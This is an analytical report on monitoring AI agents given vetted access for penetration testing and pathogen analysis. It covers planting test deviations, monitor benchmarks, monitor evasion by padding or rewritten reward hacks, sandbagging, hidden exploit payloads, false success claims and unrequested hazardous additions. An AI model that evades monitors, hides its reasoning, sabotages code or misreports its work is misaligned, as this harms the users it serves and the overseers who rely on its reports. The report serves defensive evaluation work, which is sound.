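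In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These results measure what Astra can do when told to hide and don't show that it hides anything from ordinary users. OpenAI also found no sign that the model conceals messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, so it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

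For vetted access, losing the reasoning would matter most in cases like the research model's, where the commands looked like normal attack work and only the reasoning revealed the problem. Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed a model that behaved the same way but wrote less about it. The loss should matter less in cases like Mythos 5's, where the monitor did better without the reasoning.

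Training can make the problem worse, because a model rewarded or penalised for what its reasoning contains may learn to hide its actual reasoning while its behaviour stays the same. Anthropic tries to avoid this but found that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to use the chain of thought by accident. It has since added technical protections. It also modified the blocking classifier it uses during training to avoid encouraging the model to evade it. If a developer finds a deviation in a vetted user's session, training the model not to write such things would similarly remove the evidence without necessarily removing the behaviour.

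Models may also start writing for whoever they expect to read their work. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training partly because the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. These notes weren't in its private reasoning, but they are still a reason to be careful with any explanation a monitor is likely to read.

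The design of future models could reduce the evidence further. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes text through some of the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more of its computation without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's chain of thought valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now also wants ways to audit models that go beyond it.

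Outsiders can't yet judge how well either company's monitors work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how often those transcripts get past later filters and reach a human reviewer. The Mythos 5 result illustrates the difference, because the monitor flagged one per cent of 1,881 actions, or about 19, yet Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently, but GovAI notes that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

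## Planting deviations to measure a monitor

To estimate how many deviations its monitor misses, a developer can plant known deviations in test material and count how many the monitor flags. Counting only the deviations it finds in real use leaves out the misses, and reports from employees and customers don't solve this, because people report only what they notice. The developer also has to count false alarms on permitted work of the same kind, or a monitor that flags everything will appear to work well.

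### Pairs that differ only in permission

For vetted security work, the test could have four steps:

1. Evaluators collect tasks that a vetted user could legitimately request, such as exploiting a named flaw on a named server.
2. For each task, they prepare two transcripts. One stays within the request, and the other contains a single known deviation.
3. They remove the labels, shuffle the transcripts and give them to the monitor one at a time, each with the user's request and the scope baseline.
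4. They record whether the monitor flagged each transcript, which step it flagged and what reason it gave.

The two transcripts in a pair must be equally dangerous. If the clean ones contained ordinary web code and the ones with planted deviations contained exploits, a monitor that only recognised exploit code would get a perfect score. It would then flag nearly every session of a real penetration tester.

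The simplest way to make two versions of a task equally dangerous is to change the permission and keep the model's actions the same. In one version of the tester's job, the model finds a password on the web server and uses it to log in to a backup server that the client has listed as a target. In the other, the model runs the same commands, but the client has excluded the backup server. A monitor can tell the two apart only by comparing the login with the record.

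Planting a hidden function requires changing the artefact. The tester might ask for an exploit that sends one sample file to her own collection server. The clean version does only that, while the altered version also sends the file to an address she never gave. For a false report, both transcripts can contain the same failed test, but the model reports the failure in one and claims success in the other. A biology pair could contain the same analysis of two pathogens, with the researcher asking about both in one version and only one in the other.

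Evaluators need to know which step the monitor flagged, because it can flag the right transcript for the wrong reason. If it flags the tester's original request for an exploit, it hasn't found the planted login. Evaluators should also count the pairs in which the monitor flags the deviation and passes the clean twin, because a monitor that flags 95% of both has a high detection rate but can't distinguish them.

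### A benchmark from everyday computer work

MisActBench, the benchmark that Ning and colleagues built around their definition of an aligned action, comes fairly close to this design. They ran computer-use agents on four existing tests that contain hostile instructions and kept the runs in which the attack succeeded. They found only 158 steps in which the deviation came from the agent itself, and about a sixth of those were harmful.

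The researchers therefore created more deviations. A language model chose one of 13 templates, such as deleting a file or changing network settings, fitted it to an ordinary task and picked a point where an agent might plausibly go wrong. An agent then carried out the unwanted act as a separate task. The researchers spliced its key actions into the original run and replayed the whole run, so everything after the planted act reflects its real effects. They then checked the run by hand. In one example, the user wanted the subtitles from a video, and the agent in the altered run extracted them and then deleted the video as if tidying up.

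The finished benchmark has 558 runs. The best version of the researchers' own detector, DeAction, found 76.8% of the misaligned steps, and 89.9% of its flags were correct. Two earlier methods, Task Shield and InferAct, found 73.6% and 70.1% when they used the same model, but only 61.3% and 56.0% of their flags were correct. With a different model, InferAct found 96% of the misaligned steps, but only 48.4% of its flags were correct. That is hardly better than flagging every step, since 44% of the steps are misaligned.

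The same mixture makes DeAction's flags look too reliable. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 7% of the aligned steps. At that rate, if only one step in 1,000 were misaligned, about 1% of its flags would be correct. A faster version flagged about 16% of agents' steps on ordinary tasks with no attack, though some of those steps may have been mistakes.

DeAction was better at detecting bad steps than at identifying their source. It caught 90% of the steps that followed hostile instructions, 74% of the harmful steps the agent produced by itself and 68% of the merely irrelevant ones. When Ning and colleagues had it classify the steps it had caught, it mislabelled 29% of those caused by hostile instructions as the agent's own. An investigator who relied on such a label could blame the model for a step that a third party had caused.

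DeAction both missed deviations and flagged legitimate actions. In one case, a web page that looked like documentation contained an instruction to open ten terminals to download a data set, and DeAction accepted this as part of the task. In another, it flagged an agent for closing a file window before moving to a terminal, although closing the window was reasonable. Penetration tests involve many indirect steps, so false alarms like this could be common in them.

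### Anthropic's tests of its own monitors

Anthropic's April risk update reports tests of two monitoring systems, one of which checks episodes during reinforcement learning. Anthropic tested a key component of that system on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component detected about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe problem if they had appeared in training.

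Some of the misses resemble deviations that a vetted user might face. The component didn't reliably catch hacks in which the model completed only the part of a task that would be graded. It also didn't reliably catch a hack in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it, which is much like claiming that a broken exploit works. It missed another hack because the prompt had described it as permissible, and the same could happen when a vetted user's session opens with broad permission to attack.

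Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the component reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. A single attempt lowered detection rates by 1–60%, but never enough to avoid a severe rating. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold for that rating. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistic because it doesn't train models against this monitor. Still, the comparison shows how much a monitor's score can depend on the effort put into disguising the planted hacks.

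The other system is the offline monitor for Anthropic's internal traffic. These are the results for the version that reads both prompts and replies and was in use in April:

| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% flagged |
| Real internal transcripts of reckless behaviour or security risk | 5 of 7 flagged |
| 20 hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 87% flagged |
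| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 63% flagged |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% flagged |
| Attacks that a METR staff member designed | About 7.5 of 10 strategies failed to get past the monitor |
| The best of those strategies | Almost never flagged |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% flagged |

Anthropic has added monitors since then, including a classifier for higher-risk training environments, so these figures don't describe its whole current system.

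A second stage discards about 95% of flags and summarises the most worrying of the rest for researchers. Anthropic tested this stage by adding five attack transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and four reached the end of the pipeline. This is one of the few published figures on the later filters that GovAI asked about, but with only five transcripts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Outside the test, the second stage failed to pass on two incidents in which Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted many computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both.

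Anthropic published another risk report in August. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the second stage described there cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. thezvi also lists what the monitors check for, including severe violations of the user's intent, deception in what the model tells the user and deliberate sabotage of the task. Those categories would cover most of the deviations in the penetration tester's job.

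None of these tests measured how well a monitor separates permitted attacks from unpermitted ones. MisActBench consists of everyday desktop work. Anthropic's published descriptions cover reward hacks, coding, infrastructure and alignment research, but include no matched pairs of authorised and unauthorised exploits. Offensive cyber work isn't one of the four threat models in Anthropic's August report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. No public test appears to use the paired design for vetted cyber work or pathogen analysis, so the detection rates above may not apply there.

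### Rare deviations and false alarms

Even a monitor that did well on such a test could produce mostly false alarms in use. Take 10,000 sessions, of which 10 contain a deviation, and a monitor that detects 80% of deviations and wrongly flags 2% of the other sessions (all invented figures). It flags 8 sessions correctly and about 200 wrongly, so about 4% of its flags are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

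*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the share of sessions that contain a deviation. In a test made of matched pairs, *b* is one half, and the same monitor would be right in about 98% of its flags.

Catching all ten deviations would barely help, because fewer than 5% of the monitor's flags would be correct even then. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to about 29%. A second filter can achieve such a cut, but it can also remove true flags. If it reduced false flags by a factor of 185 and lost half of the true flags, a reviewer would see about one false alarm and four real deviations, but not the other six deviations.

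Deviations may also be rarer than one in 1,000. If they were as rare as the break-ins in Anthropic's first search, which occurred in one in 23,500 runs, only about one in 590 of the original monitor's flags would be correct. But deviations must be more common than break-ins, because a model can exceed its scope without breaking into anything.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor reads every session. In the August report, ai.rud.is found sampling rates of 25% for potentially consequential tool calls from common coding tools and 0.2% for other internal traffic with signs of tool use. An evaluator who hands a transcript directly to the monitor skips this sampling stage. Suppose the system reads half of the sessions with deviations, flags 80% of those and keeps half of the flags, and a reviewer recognises 90% of the deviations that reach them. Together, the system and the reviewer find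 18% of the deviations, although the monitor would score 80% if tested alone.

Evaluators can measure the combined rate by inserting plants before the sampling stage. They should use a copy of the traffic, so that no customer receives an altered exploit. Regular planting will also show them when a safeguard stops working. Anthropic disclosed in August that from May 2025 to April 2026 its blocking biology classifiers had been off for traffic from vendors whose workers give feedback on its models. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. The fault affected about 133 million exchanges, ai.rud.is reports. Anthropic's later review found no concerning misuse, but a daily test case would have exposed the fault almost immediately.

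### Sixty plants without a miss

A monitor that catches every planted deviation in a small test may still miss several percent of deviations. If it misses a share *m*, the chance that it catches 60 independent plants in a row is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰, which is 5% when *m* is about 4.9%. At 95% confidence, 60 plants without a miss therefore rule out only miss rates above roughly 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of plants gives a good approximation of this limit. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 plants without a miss.

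The clean transcripts have the same problem, with worse consequences. If the monitor raises no alarm on 60 of them, its false-alarm rate could still be close to 5%, or about 500 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 clean transcripts without an alarm. Clean transcripts are much easier to produce than plants, so evaluators should add many unpaired ones to the test.

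These figures also hold only if the planted deviations are independent. Sixty versions of the same login to an excluded server mostly test whether the monitor can recognise that login. This is presumably why Anthropic counted the METR staff member's attacks by strategy instead of by transcript. Even then, if a model has found the one strategy that the monitor almost never catches, an average over ten strategies is a poor guide to how often the monitor will catch that model.

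### How plants differ from real deviations

A scripted deviation usually lacks the explanations a model gives for its own behaviour. In the Mythos 5 incident, such explanations misled Anthropic's offline monitor. The monitor's perfect score on invented transcripts in April gave no reason to expect this, although Anthropic may have changed the monitor between that test and the incident.

In the April results, the monitor caught every invented transcript but only five of seven real ones. Real transcripts may be harder to catch, but seven are too few to establish a difference. The fall from 87% to 32% on the hard benchmark cases suggests that planted deviations are also easier to find when little else surrounds them. Anthropic considers the 32% less relevant to its own system, which runs the monitor many times during one transcript. A developer that checks a vetted user's overnight session only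 once, at the end, would have less protection.

Results on MisActBench are more encouraging. Among deviations that didn't come from hostile instructions, DeAction caught 72.5% of the synthesised ones and 66.5% of the natural ones. The gap could be due to chance, and about half of it would be expected anyway because the synthesised deviations included more harmful acts, which DeAction caught more often. Carefully planted deviations therefore don't seem much easier to catch than natural ones, at least in desktop work.

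Evaluators can also let a model produce the deviation. Anthropic trained one to start introducing bugs into code after working across several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's audit of the model's behaviour missed the problem, while its monitoring caught it. A model like this writes its own reasoning, which makes the transcript more realistic than a script. But Anthropic hadn't trained it to hide this, so the result doesn't show that monitoring would catch a model that hid its behaviour.

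Evaluators could build planted deviations from the 2026 incidents, which contain real persuasive reasoning. For example, they could pair Opus 4.7's attack on the company that shared its target's name with a version in which the scope baseline lists that company as a target. The commands and most of the reasoning would stay the same. A monitor that flagged neither version would have accepted the model's assumption that it had permission without checking it.

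Expert labellers may still disagree about whether a planted step is a deviation. Ning and colleagues' annotators disagreed mainly about how severe a harm was. They were told to prefer "aligned" if an action could plausibly support the user's objective. In a penetration test, breaking into almost any neighbouring machine could support the objective, so expert labellers would need a rule that puts the owner's permission first. If they mislabel 5% of the planted steps, a perfect monitor will appear to miss 5% of the deviations.

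Dropping disputed pairs would make the labels more reliable but also remove many of the cases where a monitor's judgement matters most. Evaluators could instead report separate scores for agreed and disputed pairs. With code, even the clean twin needs expert review, because a model may have left an accidental flaw in it, and a monitor that finds the flaw would be marked down for a false alarm.

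## Hidden payloads, sabotage and honest error in AI-written exploit code

Exploits are hard to review because they have to do harm to work. When the penetration tester asks a model for an exploit against her client's server, she expects the code to contain a payload, the part that produces its effect on the target. The payload may open a connection from the server to her own machine, give her administrator rights or download another tool. Exploits also often contain encoded text that nobody can read at a glance. All of this is normal, so an unwanted function may look much like the code around it.

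Such a function might send the client's files to an outsider, or damage or spy on the tester's own machine, which probably holds material from other clients. It might also leave the server open long after she has told the client that the work is over. Mythos 5 aimed its malicious code at strangers, whereas a hidden function in a requested exploit would harm the person who asked for it or the client who hired her.

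### Malicious exploits that people wrote

Testers risked running exploits with hidden payloads before they used AI. They often need a proof-of-concept exploit for a known flaw, and if the reputable collections don't have one, they look on GitHub, where nobody checks what an exploit does. El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2022), in *Beyond the Surface*, call such a program malicious if it has hostile functions beyond the code it needs to exploit the named flaw. Some of the malicious programs they found tried to copy data from the machine that ran them, and others tried to install malware. Their definition also suits AI-written exploits, because it compares the program with its stated purpose and doesn't depend on how dangerous the exploit is.

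Estimates of how common these programs are have changed a lot. In an early count, reported in SC Magazine's *Fraudulent PoC exploits prevalent on GitHub*, El Yadmani and colleagues found 4,893 malicious repositories out of 47,313 (10.3%). In a June 2023 revision, they found 899 in a collection of almost the same size (1.9%), presumably because they used stricter criteria. *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) estimated that about 508 of 20,423 distinct repositories were malicious (2.5%).

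For the latest estimate, the researchers searched GitHub for the reference numbers of known flaws in three rounds between 2022 and 2024 and removed the duplicates. Their tool then flagged 5,874 repositories with possible signs of malicious code, such as fixed internet addresses, precompiled programs and encoded text. They took a random sample of 367 of these repositories and submitted the compiled programs and web domains in them to VirusTotal, which collects results from many antivirus products. An analyst with more than eight years' experience then reviewed what VirusTotal flagged.

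VirusTotal flagged something in 101 of the sampled repositories, but the analyst confirmed only 33 and classed the other 68 as likely false alarms. Antivirus products often flag hacking tools, and a legitimate exploit may well include one. The sample contained 312 repositories with compiled programs or web addresses, so the confirmed rate was about 10.5%. The researchers applied this rate to all 4,839 such repositories in their collection.

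With a sample of that size, the total could plausibly be from about 370 to 700. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out repositories that the tool didn't flag. The analyst checked 100 of those and found nothing malicious, but that result is still consistent with a malicious rate of up to about 3%, which would add roughly 400 repositories.

VirusTotal would probably be less useful for an AI-written exploit, because it works best on programs and addresses that somebody has already reported, and a model can write code that nobody has seen before. But the tester has one advantage over someone who downloads a stranger's exploit. El Yadmani and colleagues argue that a published exploit generally shouldn't contact a fixed public address, because its author can't know which system the user will test. The tester's exploit may properly contain the client's address, which she gave the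 model, but she can ask for an explanation of any other address. This check will miss a function that damages her own machine or leaves the server open without contacting anyone.

Tools can also reduce the amount of code an expert has to read closely. The median flagged repository contained 414 lines of code, but the tool picked out only two features in it. The security company Datadog ran the tool on 49 malicious exploits from a known criminal campaign, which used three mechanisms. In each case, the tool pointed to something that would have made an analyst suspicious. This is encouraging for known kinds of attack, but it doesn't show how well the tool would work against a model that was trying to evade detection.

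### Has a model done this to a tester?

The incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI describe no case in which a model, unprompted, hid a harmful function in code for an authorised tester. In the nearest case, the run that Järviniemi and colleagues re-created, Mythos 5 wrote malicious code for an open-source project. That code put the project's maintainer and users at risk, not the evaluators who had set the task.

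This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, partly because Anthropic's search excluded runs that showed no sign of internet access. A hidden function may also do nothing until the tester runs the exploit on a client's server, and a customer who finds one may well assume it was a mistake.

A model could also copy a hidden function from public code. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had security experts examine 120 failed attempts at ordinary programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 copied verbatim more often than the other five models. About one in 40 public exploit repositories appears to be malicious, so models could reproduce someone else's malicious function if they copy public exploits in the same way. An investigator should search public code for the function before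 concluding that the model invented it. A match would make copying the more likely explanation, though the model might still have recognised what it was copying.

### How often ordinary code has flaws

An exploit that doesn't work or a patch that leaves the vulnerability open is harder to interpret than an added function, because models often write flawed code. To judge whether a flaw is suspicious, an investigator needs to know how often the model produces it when it isn't sabotaging the work.

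Wu and colleagues built three tasks around each of 150 real vulnerabilities, ranging from completing a function to rebuilding a large part of a program. The instructions described what the code should do and didn't mention security. Six leading models produced working code in 73.6–91.3% of tasks, but their code both worked and avoided the vulnerability in only 16.4–25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked in 89.1% of tasks and was also secure in 24.7% of all tasks, so about 72% of its working programs were vulnerable.

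These tasks are harder than average because each comes from code where human programmers had already made a mistake, and because the researchers favoured complicated cases. Some of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, and a Qwen model helped write the tests and instructions. That model ranked in the middle of the models tested, so there is no obvious sign that it benefited.

Other measurements vary widely:

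- *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test with 105 tasks in C and C++, in which the best combination of agent and model was correct and secure 23.8% of the time.
- *Broken by Default* (2026) found vulnerabilities in 48.4–62.4% of the outputs of seven models, most of them older or smaller ones.
- *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub.

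The GitHub figure is probably lower because many of those files do nothing related to security, and people may have corrected some before publishing them. Since the rates depend so heavily on the task, an investigator can't apply a benchmark's rate to the tester's job. These studies also measured ordinary software, not exploits, and didn't test the work of vetted customers.

Existing code can also affect how often models write insecure code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. The two tasks in each of 20 pairs made the same request, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. All five models wrote secure code less often in the insecure version, by 25 to 49 percentage points. GPT-5.6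 Sol fell from 91% to 42%.

A patch for a badly written system is therefore more likely to have a flaw, even without sabotage by the model. When Sun and colleagues told the agents to follow the project's style, the gap widened. Warning them not to copy bugs narrowed it but didn't close it. If a model writes worse patches for one client than for another, the first thing to compare is the code each client gave it.

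### DeepSeek-R1 and irrelevant political terms

A flaw rate is more suspicious when it changes with something irrelevant to the work. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports such a change in DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. It varied the phrase in the instructions that said who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

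CrowdStrike sent each task to the model five times under each of 121 versions of the instructions, which gave 250 responses per version and 30,250 in total. Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the responses, and on these the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instructions included no customer or place, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the figures work out at 43%, or about eight percentage points. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong.

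In a follow-up on larger programs, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked for a web application, using several of the sensitive terms in its requests, and every attempt had severe vulnerabilities. One application worked but left its administration page open to anyone, and 35% of the attempts stored passwords insecurely. When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website instead, the results had some flaws, but much less severe ones. The comparison is weaker because the two requests differed in more than the name of the group, and CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of attempts.

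The published numbers for the main experiment are less decisive than they look. If the 19% also came from 250 responses, a gap as large as the one for Tibet would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But with 121 versions, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. CrowdStrike calls several of its differences statistically significant but gives no p-values and doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. The shared political theme is better evidence, because differences due to chance would not depend on the subject of the phrases.

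The Tibet example also changes both the kind of customer and the location. The model may write different code for an industrial control system regardless of where the system is. CrowdStrike doesn't report a figure for the same system with no location given, or with a location in the United States, which would separate the two effects.

Several explanations don't involve a model trying to harm anyone:

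- DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow Chinese political rules and accidentally taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, which then affected its code. CrowdStrike considers this plausible and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose.
- The political terms may have distracted the model from the programming. In some cases it considered whether Falun Gong was too sensitive a subject, planned the code anyway and then refused.
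- Refusals may have changed the mix of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, and if it refused the easier ones more often, the code it did write would look worse.
- The scoring model may have reacted to political terms in the code, if CrowdStrike didn't remove them first.

The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant words can affect the quality of a model's code, but much weaker evidence of sabotage. DeepSeek-R1 is also an old model, so its figures are a poor guide to the models in the access programmes. The idea behind the test still applies to those models, because a tester usually tells the model something about her client.

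### Telling sabotage from error

Suppose the tester works for a human-rights group, and the model gives her a patch that leaves the flaw open. She suspects that it writes worse code for this client. The developer could give the model the same task many times, naming the client in half the runs and a neutral organisation in the other half. Everything else has to stay the same, including the surrounding code.

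Imagine that 19% of the patches for the neutral organisation are flawed and 27% of those for the client. A standard way to judge the gap is to divide it by its expected random variation:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two flaw rates and *n* is the number of samples for each name. With 100 samples each, the random variation is about 0.059, so *z* is 0.08 / 0.059, or about 1.35. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time, so the developer couldn't tell the two rates apart. With 1,000 samples each, *z* is about 4.3, and chance would produce such a gap only about once in 50,000 experiments. The developer would need about 430 samples for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual threshold.

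The samples should cover many tasks, because the results of a thousand attempts at one patch may not apply to anything else the client asks for. The developer should also choose the comparison in advance, because trying 50 possible triggers and reporting the worst would recreate the problem with CrowdStrike's 121 versions.

Even a *z* of 4.3 shows only that the client's name affects the flaw rate. In the study by Sun and colleagues, insecure surrounding code produced gaps of up to 49 points without any sign of a motive. The developer therefore needs other evidence to explain why the rate changes.

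| Question | Answer that would suggest sabotage | How an honest model could give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the flaw rate change with the client? | It rises when only the name changes | The name makes the model picture a different kind of job |
| Whom does the flaw benefit? | Only someone with a particular password or address | The model left in an example from a manual |
| Did the model run the checks it claims? | The log shows that it ran none, or that they failed | It assumed that a similar, earlier test was enough |
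| Does the model find the flaw when it reviews the code? | It finds the same flaw in other code but denies it here | It repeats the misunderstanding that caused the flaw |

The most useful question about a single flaw is probably who benefits from it. Programmers often forget to add a check to a form, and any intruder who finds the gap can use it. A flaw that admits only someone with a particular password is much harder to produce by accident, especially if the tester can't find that password in the request, the project or public code.

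False assurances are a weaker sign of sabotage because models also give them in ordinary work. DeepSeek-R1 described its insecure payment code as a "secure foundation" for financial transactions. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro often blamed the test environment instead of running the project's own scripts, and Kimi K3 dismissed security problems that its own tests revealed because "the test is too strict". The models had no client to harm in these benchmarks, so the excuses look more like carelessness than sabotage. False assurances still mislead the tester, even if the flaw was accidental.

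Reviewing also gives limited information. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable code written by three of the five models they tested and asked each model whether its own code contained any bugs. The models identified the right flaw in 64–76% of cases. In separate copies of the same conversations, the researchers asked why the model had written the code that way, and in 75–79% of cases it said it had followed similar code elsewhere. But when nobody asked, all five models rarely or never warned about the flaw in their final messages. Three never did, and the highest rate was 11.8% of cases, for Claude Opus 5.5.

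A model can therefore recognise a flaw in its own code afterwards without having known about it while writing. Failing to recognise the flaw isn't suspicious either. *SecProbe* (2026) tested how well coding agents find and repair vulnerabilities, and no combination of model and software fully succeeded in more than 30% of runs.

The developer would learn more by showing the patch to a fresh copy of the model that knows nothing about the client, and comparing its review with one from the original copy that wrote the patch. If fresh copies nearly always find the flaw and the original copy nearly always denies it, something in the earlier conversation is affecting the review. The original copy might be hiding the flaw, or it might be relying too heavily on its earlier reasoning. Repeating the comparison with a neutral client would help separate these explanations.

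Other models provide another baseline. On 252 of the 450 tasks that Wu and colleagues set, none of the six models produced a secure solution, so a flaw there is almost no evidence of motive. A flaw that every other model avoids deserves more attention. But on another 62 tasks, only one model produced a secure solution, so models differ a great deal for ordinary reasons.

A reminder about security can also help. Adding one sentence that asked for code without plausible vulnerabilities raised the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was both working and secure from 24.7% to 46.2%. Carelessness is a good explanation for flaws that disappear this way. Flaws that remain may come from ignorance, since the same sentence improved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result by only 1.1 percentage points.

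### What one exploit or patch can prove

An expert can prove what a single exploit does by running it in isolation. If it sends files to an unlisted address every time, it contains a function the tester didn't ask for. One exploit isn't enough to establish how often the model's code is flawed or how the model would have treated another client, and it usually isn't enough to tell whether the model intended the flaw.

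A flaw or hidden function in code is stronger evidence of sabotage if honest models rarely produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model sabotages one patch in 10,000, that sabotage always leaves a flaw, and that 25% of honest patches also have one. Only about one flawed patch in 2,500 would be sabotaged. Now suppose that the model sabotages exploits at the same rate, that half of the sabotaged exploits send files to an unlisted address, and that one honest exploit in 100,000 does too. About 83% of the exploits that send files to an unlisted address would be sabotaged. That share would fall to about 33% if honest models produced such exploits ten times as often, for instance by copying malicious exploits from GitHub.

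An unexplained outside address is therefore a good reason to stop using the model for this work and open an investigation, but it is not conclusive by itself. A single patch that fails to fix the vulnerability justifies little more than asking for a better one. Several such patches that all help the same outsider would be much stronger evidence of sabotage.

The client needs the flaw repaired even if the model made it by mistake, because an intruder can use it just as easily. The repair shouldn't wait for a statistical investigation, since one with 1,000 samples may take longer than an intruder needs, and agents that later work on the same code may copy the flaw. Before repairing anything, the tester should save the original code, her request, the transcript and the exact model version, since the developer will need them all to repeat the task.

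## Biology: unrequested escalation in pathogen analysis

When a biologist asks a model to analyse a pathogen, the document it returns may include a harmful paragraph she never asked for. An expert can run a suspicious software exploit in isolation and watch what it does, but this paragraph becomes dangerous when the wrong person reads it. A firewall can't prevent that, because the text makes no network connections or login attempts.

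Unrequested escalation occurs when a researcher asks for an analysis and the model adds information or proposals that the analysis doesn't need and that help someone cause more harm than the analysis alone would. An addition doesn't count if the researcher asked for it or implied that she wanted it. Ordinary digressions don't count either, because they don't increase the hazard.

A careful colleague also brings up dangers without being asked. He might tell a researcher that her sample looks more hazardous than her laboratory can safely handle, and that she should call the biosafety officer before growing more of it. His warning helps her contain the hazard, whereas an escalation helps someone increase it. A warning also needs little technical detail. If he explained how to produce the hazard, that would be an escalation even though he meant well.

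Suppose a researcher at a public-health laboratory has a sample from an outbreak and asks whether it differs from earlier samples in a way that would make the standard treatment less effective.

| Answer | What the model writes | Effect on the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The treatment will probably work less well, with the evidence and the model's confidence in it | None beyond what she asked to know |
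| Thorough | The same, plus another possible explanation, a safe way to check it and advice to review containment first | The advice lowers the risk |
| Escalating | The same, plus a ranked list of further changes that would make the treatment fail completely | Someone could use the list to make something worse than the sample |

The model may have written the third answer only because it tries to be complete. The list would still be model-initiated, and it would be reckless if the model had noted the danger in its reasoning and included it anyway. If the researcher had instead asked which changes to look for in future samples, some kind of list would be necessary, and a reviewer would have to judge how much detail it needed. If she reads an unrequested list and asks for more, whatever follows is user-directed.

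### What approved biologists can get

Anthropic's filter previously blocked only questions related to biological weapons. Digital Today reported that Anthropic extended it to biology and chemistry in general with Fable 5, after concluding that well-funded malicious groups could conduct high-risk research through questions that looked harmless. Anthropic later rewrote the filter's rules, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5, according to The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe*.

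Approved researchers can use the Mythos models instead. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced an access programme, developed with the US government, for Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The programme relaxes the life-science safeguards, so Mythos should be able to do the virology that Fable routes to a weaker model.

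Most scientists would hardly notice the difference between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a general benchmark of scientific research. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported in June that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. For a virologist they would trigger constantly, so they would be as useless for detecting a deviation in her sessions as they are in a penetration tester's.

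OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May, the Miami Herald reported. The programme offers free use of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-science research, for defensive work such as disease surveillance and developing medical countermeasures, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. It also extends access to selected government partners in the US and allied countries, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Early participants include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, a coalition that develops vaccines against epidemics. The announcement describes what GPT-Rosalind is for but doesn't specify which refusals the model drops.

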